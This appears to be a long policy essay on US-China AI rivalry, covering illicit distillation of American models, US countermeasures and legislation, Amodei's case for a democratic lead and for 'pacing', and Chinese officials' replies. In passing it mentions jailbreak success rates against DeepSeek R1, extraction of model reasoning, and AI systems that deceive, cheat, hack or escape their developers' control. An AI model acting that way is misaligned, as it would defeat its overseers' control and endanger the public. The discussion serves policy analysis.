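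Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals. This is plausible, because a student model trained on thousands of coding answers learns to code but does not learn to refuse a request for help with a bioweapon. Its developer would have to teach it that separately. Chinese developers can add restrictions when they want to. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to steer its own models away from censored subjects. Anthropic did not publish tests comparing the safeguards of distilled models with those of independently trained models, so it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from distillation and how much from a developer's neglect of safety or its decision to release the weights.

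The claim about national advantage has the most support, but only in a modest form. Distillation saves a developer time and money. The September advisory disputes DeepSeek's widely repeated training cost of $5.6 million because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

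Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, addressed distillation in his testimony to the House committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). He argued that Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones so consistently that independent innovation is a very unlikely explanation. One would expect a steady gap if Chinese developers were distilling American models, but also if they were learning from published research or copying design choices that had already worked, so the pattern cannot distinguish between these explanations. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article in favour of sanctions, likewise says the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory.

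Better evidence comes from Z.AI, which planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The source is one unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If this account is right, at least one leading Chinese developer relied on answers from American models enough that losing access to them helped delay a release. Yet in the same month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three times its size. Distillation seems to have mattered to Z.AI, but not to have been its only source of progress.

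The military danger is harder to assess from public evidence. Just Security's article argues that copied abilities pass from Chinese companies into military and intelligence systems, but it cites no particular case. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has said that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A partial copy may still help an army, though it would not put China level with the United States.

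### What Washington has done

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a centre where AI companies could share security information, partly to counter distillation. On 23 April 2026 Kratsios followed it with a memorandum to federal agencies. He promised that the government would tell American companies about the methods and actors behind distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum named no company and imposed no penalty. Lawfare doubted that it would frighten China's laboratories. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

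The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 15 April, proposed a stronger measure. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out a "model extraction attack", defined as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must involve evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid training other models this way.

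Its penalties include possible placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American firms generally need a licence to supply. The president would also have discretion to freeze a company's assets. Just Security's article supports this discretion because it would let the president offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped.

The bill's definitions lend some support to the Chinese complaint about double standards. The bill protects only models with American owners and penalizes only foreign companies. An American developer would face no penalty under it for training on the answers of a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms, whether the competitor was American or Chinese.

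The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The bill still had to pass both chambers, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Center for Data Innovation wanted changes first so that the law would not discourage legitimate research.

In June Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from theft, including distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The September advisory suggested that developers share more information. It also said they could subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, show them less reasoning or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. These changes make the collected answers less useful for training, but a legitimate customer with unusual habits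 could also get worse answers without knowing why.

Anthropic introduced further defences in October. One stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning in a form suitable for training. By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Department imposed a new restriction on 19 November, but it targets Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres rather than their use of American models.

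## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

American officials and companies fight distillation because they think America's lead in AI is worth protecting. Their reason for thinking so is the China argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whatever any single company or country decides.
2. Whoever leads in it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
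3. It would be much worse for the Chinese state to hold that lead than for democracies to hold it.
4. If American companies held back, Chinese companies would not.
5. American or allied companies should therefore stay at the frontier.

Few people who use the argument set out every step, and its proponents disagree about what follows. Some want America to develop AI as fast as it can, while Amodei wants it to slow down, but only by as much as its lead allows.

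### Who makes the argument

Amodei has written the most about this argument, and his view has changed. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", as the technology analyst Paul Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). But in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead by securing its supply chain, scaling up AI quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition.

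In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He fears that if one country's armed forces controlled such a system and no other country had one as capable, the others could hardly defend themselves. The same government could also use it to monitor and manipulate its own people. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that might do this because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

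Anthropic uses a related argument to explain why it exists. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes a company statement that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This reasoning would hold even if China had no AI industry, since the less careful developers could be American.

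Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case in similar terms in a July 2024 *Washington Post* article. He described a choice between AI that the United States and its allies develop and share widely, and AI that authoritarian governments use to entrench their power. More recently, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he has emphasised two dangers that could arise in any country: that humans lose control of AI systems, and that one person or company gains too much power through them.

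Others have used the argument to oppose restraint of any kind. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives both examples and points out that the businessmen who tell the story of a race benefit from it.

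The Trump administration also makes a more commercial version of the argument, in which America wins if the rest of the world runs on American chips, data centres and models. Its AI Action Plan calls for exports of this whole "technology stack". On this view, market share matters more than who first reaches some level of capability. Amodei rejects this argument when people use it to justify selling chips to China. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. His company also wants the world to adopt American AI, so the dispute is mainly about whether China should be among the customers.

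### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is the most detailed corporate version of the argument. It describes two futures that depend on what American policymakers do now.

| | Democracies far ahead | China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chips | Washington has closed most of the gaps in its export controls | China buys some American chips, smuggles others and rents more in overseas data centres |
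| Use at home | AI speeds up growth and research in America | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster, including in its armed forces |
| World markets | Most countries use American AI; Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Hacking | American networks become harder to break into | Chinese military hackers reach more critical infrastructure |

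In the first future, China would not match an American breakthrough of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would have time to set rules for the technology. In the second, close competition would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also favours safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if the United States is far ahead.

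The two futures differ in how well America defends its lead, but in both, AI systems do what their owners want. Neither includes a swarm of agents that escapes its developer, an American government that uses AI against its own citizens, or an agreement with Beijing to develop AI more slowly. The scenarios therefore illustrate the case for a lead without testing it against the main objections. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the future it recommends, because it would face fewer Chinese competitors. Frazier, who admires much of Amodei's thinking, advises policymakers to keep a "healthy skepticism" for this kind of reason.

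### Capability, adoption and military use

A country can lead by having the most capable models, the widest use of AI, or the most effective military AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes Amodei for moving from the first kind of lead to the third without explaining how one leads to the other. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard would ask whether any supposed lead holds outside a benchmark, whether the other side has countermeasures, and whether the lead will survive the next model release.

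Anthropic accepts part of this. It regards capability as the most important front in the competition but lists three others: adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

Military power requires more than a good model. To field a fleet of AI-driven drones, a country has to obtain minerals, make components, build factories, train engineers and move the drones to the battlefield. China is strong in several of these areas. Software can reach the battlefield faster, though. Anthropic thinks that within weeks a government could deploy a new ability to find security flaws or coordinate drones.

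Observers disagree about how much China's armed forces already benefit from its commercial AI. Triolo wrote in 2025 that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no military links. Anthropic says the Chinese military is acquiring commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Both statements could be true, because an army can use a model without close ties to its developer, especially if anyone can download it. They suggest that China's armed forces could use civilian progress, but give little indication of how much better American models would have to be to prevent this.

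### Will someone build it anyway?

Amodei thinks powerful AI probably became inevitable when humanity invented the transistor. He considers the recipe very simple: the right data and a great deal of computing power. He argues that if one company refuses to build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

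Even if that is right, it shows only that someone will build powerful AI eventually. A company deciding what to do in 2027 needs to know how soon. The timing depends partly on who can get advanced chips, as Amodei accepts when he argues that withholding them could delay autocracies by a few years. But if control over chips can delay China, governments could use the same control to delay American developers, so the timing is partly a political decision.

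His reply is that nobody can persuade authoritarian governments to give up something so valuable, or enforce a promise to do so. Any control over hardware also weakens over time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing, but they expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available machines in the long run. Limits on chips can delay the technology by years, but probably can't prevent it for good. A few years would still be valuable to developers who want time to make their systems safe.

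Amodei's confidence that no one can substantially slow AI is a little odd. In the same essay he criticises pessimists who deduce from first principles that AI will turn on humanity, saying that clean-sounding stories about AI often prove wrong. His own claim is also a prediction about something that has never happened before, and by September he was calling for a slowdown himself.

Powerful AI may also take longer than he expects. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many estimates have since moved much earlier. If the older ones prove more accurate, a lead of several months in 2026 will have little bearing on who leads when powerful AI arrives.

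### Does a lead of months become lasting power?

The case for a lasting advantage depends largely on recursive self-improvement. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead when its AI starts making research six times faster. Over those six months it makes as much progress as it would previously have made in three years. Its rival then gets the same speed-up. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability is much wider. For the advantage to last, the leader must either extend its lead or use those months to do something its rival cannot reverse, such as disabling the rival's data centres.

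Anthropic expects the leading AI developer to widen its lead. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its algorithms. As models take over more of this research, the extra chips also let it run more AI researchers. Amodei calls the result a "runaway advantage" and says that authoritarian countries must not be the first to reach this feedback loop.

Falling costs, however, make a lead in AI harder to keep. In early 2025, at CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability fell about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $250 million a year later and a little over $60 million the year after that. A country that is behind can therefore acquire last year's abilities cheaply. Amodei's answer was that $1 billion would still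 buy a better model than $60 million, so export controls on chips would keep China from the best ones. He is probably right, but although the leader would always have a better model, it would not keep any particular ability to itself for long. For a lead to do lasting damage, a short monopoly on an ability would have to be enough.

An AI that finds security flaws might be such a case. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This argument is more concrete than most claims about a decisive lead, but the advantage would shrink as defenders obtained similar tools and repaired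 their software.

Sceptics also point out that inventions take time to change a country. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the view that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and everyday use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by dominating the newest industries. America overtook Britain this way, by widely adopting new methods for making machines. On Ding's account, training enough ordinary engineers may matter more than having the best model for six months. Triolo thinks China has major advantages in deploying AI at scale, including a long-term plan for producing energy.

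Amodei could reply that a country of geniuses would speed up adoption as well as invention because AI, unlike past technologies, could design its own factories and train its own users. But the AI systems would still have to wait for power stations to be built and physical experiments to finish, so the historical pattern might weaken without disappearing.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to domination. Amodei worries that powerful AI could make a nuclear deterrent useless by finding nuclear submarines or blinding the satellites that detect missile launches. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Other researchers argue that spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Nobody can test these claims in advance, and Amodei is not sure of his own but considers the risk too serious to take.

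The prospect of a lasting American advantage could itself be dangerous, because Chinese leaders who thought it was imminent would have a reason to act first. The danger grows with how decisive the lead is expected to be. Triolo fears that they might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, when they would not otherwise have considered it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of runaway AI progress would make an attack more likely.

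### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei and Anthropic argue that powerful AI could remove this limit on their power by doing the work of informers, censors and police. They point to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against Uyghurs and other minorities. China also exports surveillance technology to other autocratic governments.

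This is strong evidence of how the Chinese government might use better AI on the people it rules, but weaker evidence that an American lead would protect them. A government does not need the world's best model to read messages and recognise faces, and a model a year or two behind may be good enough. Amodei says even if several powers had equally powerful AI, each could repress its own population and become very difficult to overthrow. He also says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. An American lead may therefore do more for countries that China could otherwise threaten than for people in China.

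Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take less care over safety. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that, when testers used a common jailbreak, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic says more recent Chinese models show the same weakness.

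These figures support the claim that American developers do more to stop people misusing their models. They don't measure how well a developer controls a model that acts by itself, and the best-known failure of that kind happened at OpenAI.

### What if nobody controls the system?

Leading in AI is useful only if the leader can control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three dangers: a rival may win, the race may start a war, or everyone may lose control of the AI. A superintelligent system with its own goals would not serve the United States any better than China. They say racing would make losing control more likely because building a powerful system takes less time than building one that is also safe.

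Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he treats AI as an obedient tool of the state that owns it. Amodei's September essay partly answers this objection by considering both outcomes. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that projects linked to the Communist Party would run alignment risks (the risks of an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) "that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if the projects escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. But his confidence in American companies is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where he describes the attack on Hugging Face and admits to similar incidents at Anthropic.

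A better reply is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a "healthy lead" could give up part of it to do more work on alignment when the danger was greatest. A country with a rival just behind it would risk losing its lead by doing so. Amodei makes the same point when he describes a lead as a buffer that lets democracies build AI more carefully.

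Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead in AI to proceed more cautiously. They write that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A lead gives a country time to be cautious but does not ensure that it will be. Caution in one country does not protect it from an uncontrolled system built in another, so the leader would also need to share what it learned or keep less careful developers from catching up.

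Even some people who want America to win warn that a close race could go badly. Wang had told Trump that America must win, but in the same year he wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They warned that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. They wrote that it would amount to "global Russian roulette" if several powers did this at once.

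### Concentrated power at home

Amodei ranks China first among those who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. Democracies have courts, constitutions and soldiers who may refuse an unlawful order, but a small group of officials could run an army of drones or a surveillance system without the cooperation these safeguards depend on. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

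He proposes using AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and wants close oversight of autonomous weapons. He concedes that American law may be inadequate. For example, recording every conversation in a public place would probably be constitutional, and AI could use the recordings to infer each citizen's loyalties.

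The China argument requires only that democracies be safer than the Chinese state, and most people who live in a democracy would probably accept that they are. The comparison is less reassuring because, in Anthropic's scenarios, a few American developers and whichever administration is in office would hold the power. A citizen of Germany or Japan would have no vote on how either used it. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could give an American leader the means to become a dictator. A wide lead over China would remove one of the few outside checks on such a leader.

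The comparison can support keeping China from dominating, but supporting domination by the United States would require a further argument that American institutions could restrain whoever controlled the technology.

### From having a lead to going at full speed

If all four premises are true, they give American companies a reason to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but they do not show how far ahead the companies need to be or how much risk they should take to get there. If the United States were eight months ahead and lost five months by developing more slowly, it would still be three months ahead, provided that China's pace did not change. Anyone who argues for top speed needs to show that the extra five months of lead are worth more than the safety work that could have been done in that time.

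If there is a point of no return, a level of AI capability at which the first country to arrive can never be caught, and nobody knows where it is, then any delay could leave a country permanently behind. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage, although the runaway advantage Amodei describes comes close to a finish line. But a point of no return would also be the worst time to have an AI system that nobody controlled, so it makes care more valuable as well as speed.

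Amodei accepts the premises but still wants to slow down. He once told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead" if America restrained its developers. In January 2026 he still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He saw a path only to "a slight moderation", within the time that chip controls would provide. A critic on the LessWrong forum, in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, was appalled that the supposedly responsible developer could offer so little against a danger that might kill everyone.

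By September, Amodei was proposing "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He thinks extra time would be far more useful now than in 2023, because researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and hack. He still uses the argument from competition with China to limit how much democracies may slow down. According to Bauschard's account, they may slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

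Amodei says that an extra year or two for work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but in May his company, Anthropic, put the American lead at several months or more. If the lead is much less than a year, democracies cannot slow down by a year without losing it. They would also have to keep some of the lead to avoid the close race that Anthropic warns against. Amodei's plan therefore needs either a longer lead, such as the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's preferred scenario, or some restraint from China.

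Other supporters of pacing think America has more room to slow down than this. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's position. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, the United States could use those chips to regain any lead it had lost. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of roughly one to two years, about as much time as Amodei wants.

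## Whether Chinese officials and developers see a race

People who disagree about how much the United States can safely slow down mostly assume that China is in the same race. A contest is a race if at least two parties can compete, they want the same thing, and each adjusts its speed to the other's. Two countries that build railways quickly are not racing if each would build just as fast without the other. People can also race without calling it a race, so what Chinese officials say about AI is only partial evidence of whether China is racing.

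### The case that the race is a Western story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is a leading critic of the idea that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls it plausible that the leading country could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely. But he calls the story of a race towards that point a "dangerous fiction".

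One of his co-authors set out the argument in *Transformer*, dating American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to a *New Yorker* report that the article cites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim about China as a sales pitch.

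*The three main doctrines* gives this view some indirect support. It describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else, and the believers it quotes are mostly American, including Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks. But a survey that draws largely on English-language sources would find mostly Western believers in any case, and the paper also names Alibaba, alongside Meta, as an established company aiming for superintelligence.

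These works are not independent. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues, who write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", cite a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh's team on the American side. Agreement among these works therefore adds little, and the case has to rest on the Chinese evidence.

### Who would be racing

The United States and China can both compete in AI. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) calls them the two "AI superpowers" because each has its own infrastructure, research and commercial applications.

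It is less clear that China competes as a single party. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which the article considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is evidence against a secret Manhattan Project, since transferring that many chips would be hard to hide. But the two countries' companies can still race with their governments' encouragement. Private companies own most of the computing power in the United States too, and the country is still seen as competing.

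### Whether they want the same thing

China's main policy documents mostly concern using AI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, and its most urgent concerns are economic growth and demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. *China's AI Strategy*, by the consultancy analyst Balavadze (2026), summarises the official ambition as making AI as ubiquitous as electricity by 2030 and building an "intelligent society" by 2035.

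The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses rather than a machine that surpasses humanity. The *Global Times* drew the contrast more crudely in a July editorial, claiming that China treats AI like nuclear energy and America treats it like nuclear weapons. *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”，专家：暴露了美方焦虑感，贼喊捉贼* (索, 2026), an article on the newspaper's website, repeats the comparison and accuses the American armed forces of misusing AI in Iran.

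The editorial is propaganda. The plans are better evidence because they set priorities for ministries and local governments. However, they would not reveal a secret military programme, and they do not determine what a private developer hopes to build.

Several private developers hope to build AGI. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said so, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective. These executives decide what their companies do, but such statements also help attract investors and researchers, as they do in California.

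Transformer counters that Chinese companies spend far less. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This doesn't show that Zhipu's aims are modest, since it may have been unable to raise more money or buy more chips. A better point is that Chinese researchers disagree about what AGI requires. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A laboratory that shares his view might work on robots instead of ever larger language models.

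Some Chinese officials also describe AI as a contest. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had become the main field of technological competition and a new arena for strategic rivalry between major powers. He did not say that the rivalry was about reaching superintelligence. The translation is from The Insider, a Russian news site that was summarising the *Washington Post*. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson saying in June that AI should not become "an arena of confrontation". Diplomats address foreigners, while Chen was writing in a journal run by China's internet regulator, so his article may be closer to what security officials tell one another.

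American witnesses have made much stronger claims. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies, above all AI. He cited its "dual circulation" strategy, which he described as making China self-sufficient while leaving other countries dependent on its products. According to Transformer, Chhabra was one of the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls, and Anthropic wants to keep those controls, so he has reasons to see China this way. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as religious dogma and ignoring contrary evidence.

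Claims about Chinese state spending need similar care. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, but his company was winning Pentagon contracts at the time.

The United States and China compete most clearly for customers. The Trump administration wants the world to run on American technology. In *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a column in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, 胡 (2026) rejects the American talk of heroes and villains but boasts that Chinese models handle more than 60 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter and that African developers overwhelmingly choose them. This is a contest for market share, and the loser would give up money and influence, though not necessarily permanently.

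### Whether one side's speed depends on the other's

Chinese leaders did react to American progress. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese companies relied on Meta's free models, and leaders feared that the country would fall permanently behind, according to an article republished by The Northlines, a regional newspaper in India. When DeepSeek released a competitive model, Premier Li Qiang said that China finally had one "it can be proud of". Fear of being left behind gives a government a reason to hurry, so this reaction is probably the best evidence that America's pace affects China's.

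Much of the dependence comes from access to chips and American models rather than from motivation. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money. IT Brief New Zealand reported the remark secondhand, from an American supporter of chip controls who quoted it in a debate at Johns Hopkins University, but it fits other accounts of the company. American policy can slow DeepSeek by limiting its supplies, even if the company still wants to move just as fast. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so faster American progress can speed them up even if they feel no rivalry.

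There is little public evidence that China would slow down if America did. If Beijing's plans are motivated mainly by economic growth and an ageing workforce, they would probably continue at much the same speed. This weakens the case for America to race, because China may not be pursuing the goal that Americans fear it will reach first. It also weakens the hope that American restraint alone would lead China to hold back.

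### How China answered the calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay gave Chinese officials a direct reason to comment on slowing AI development. In it, he called for cooperation with China but also for tighter limits on its access to chips, and most of the replies focused on the limits.

The *Global Times* responded on 13 September, a day after the essay appeared, with its charge of a "Cold War playbook". According to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, the commentary granted that fast AI progress had brought a real danger of losing control and that the whole world shared the problem. But it argued that pacing would be pointless if it excluded China, one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, because splitting the industry would make accidents more likely.

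The Foreign Ministry was milder. On 14 September its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese wording in 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本* is closer to "spreading various threat narratives" than to "fear-mongering". A Reuters reporter had asked him about slowing AI development and about the claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, and he seems to have answered only the second part. He did not reject a slower pace in any of the reported remarks.

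Chen's article came out on the same weekend, and some reports treated it as another reply to Amodei. He had probably written it earlier, since journals rarely commission and print a minister's article within a day. The article is therefore better evidence of what already worried him than of his reaction to Amodei. In passages quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he warned that American models could find security flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. Anthropic makes nearly the same argument about a Chinese model with those abilities.

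Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, admitted in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) that some people in Chinese technology circles took Amodei's warning as a sincere attempt to protect humanity. Hu respected them and agreed that Amodei wanted to reduce the risk, but thought he also wanted to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. Hu believed American companies needed relief from Chinese models that were nearly as good and much cheaper.

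The most detailed reply came after Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and should not be held back because of one concern or another. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports his remarks secondhand from the *South China Morning Post*. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

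Gao's refusal had an exception that headlines left out. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Recursive self-improvement, which worries Amodei most, could produce such systems. Gao and Amodei may therefore disagree less about what is dangerous than about whether to restrain a whole industry before the danger appears. Both men have a stake in the outcome, since Gao's laboratory, like Amodei's company, develops AI.

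### Chinese arguments for restraint

Senior Chinese officials have warned several times about losing control of AI. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026, Premier Li Qiang spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if regulation fell behind, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, a senior diplomat, said AI must stay under human control, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. Beijing gives up little by making these speeches, and they help it look responsible. Both officials called for rules and cooperation, but neither asked anyone to build less capable models.

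Scientists have gone further. In 2024 Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" that AI development should not cross, including one against systems that would substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong called for mandatory incident reporting, which is stricter than the FMF's voluntary agreement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will break the limits they have set for it. His warning is a reason to stop short of those limits, although Kanchwala does not report him drawing this conclusion.

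Other Chinese experts doubt that a pause could work. After Anthropic first raised the idea in June 2026, researchers at a Fudan University institute noted that the company had filed for its stock-market listing three days earlier. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), also argues that outsiders could not detect secret training and that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". The researchers think that competition keeps every government, presumably including their own, from holding back, which suggests that Americans are not alone in believing in a race.

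### Could talk of a race create one?

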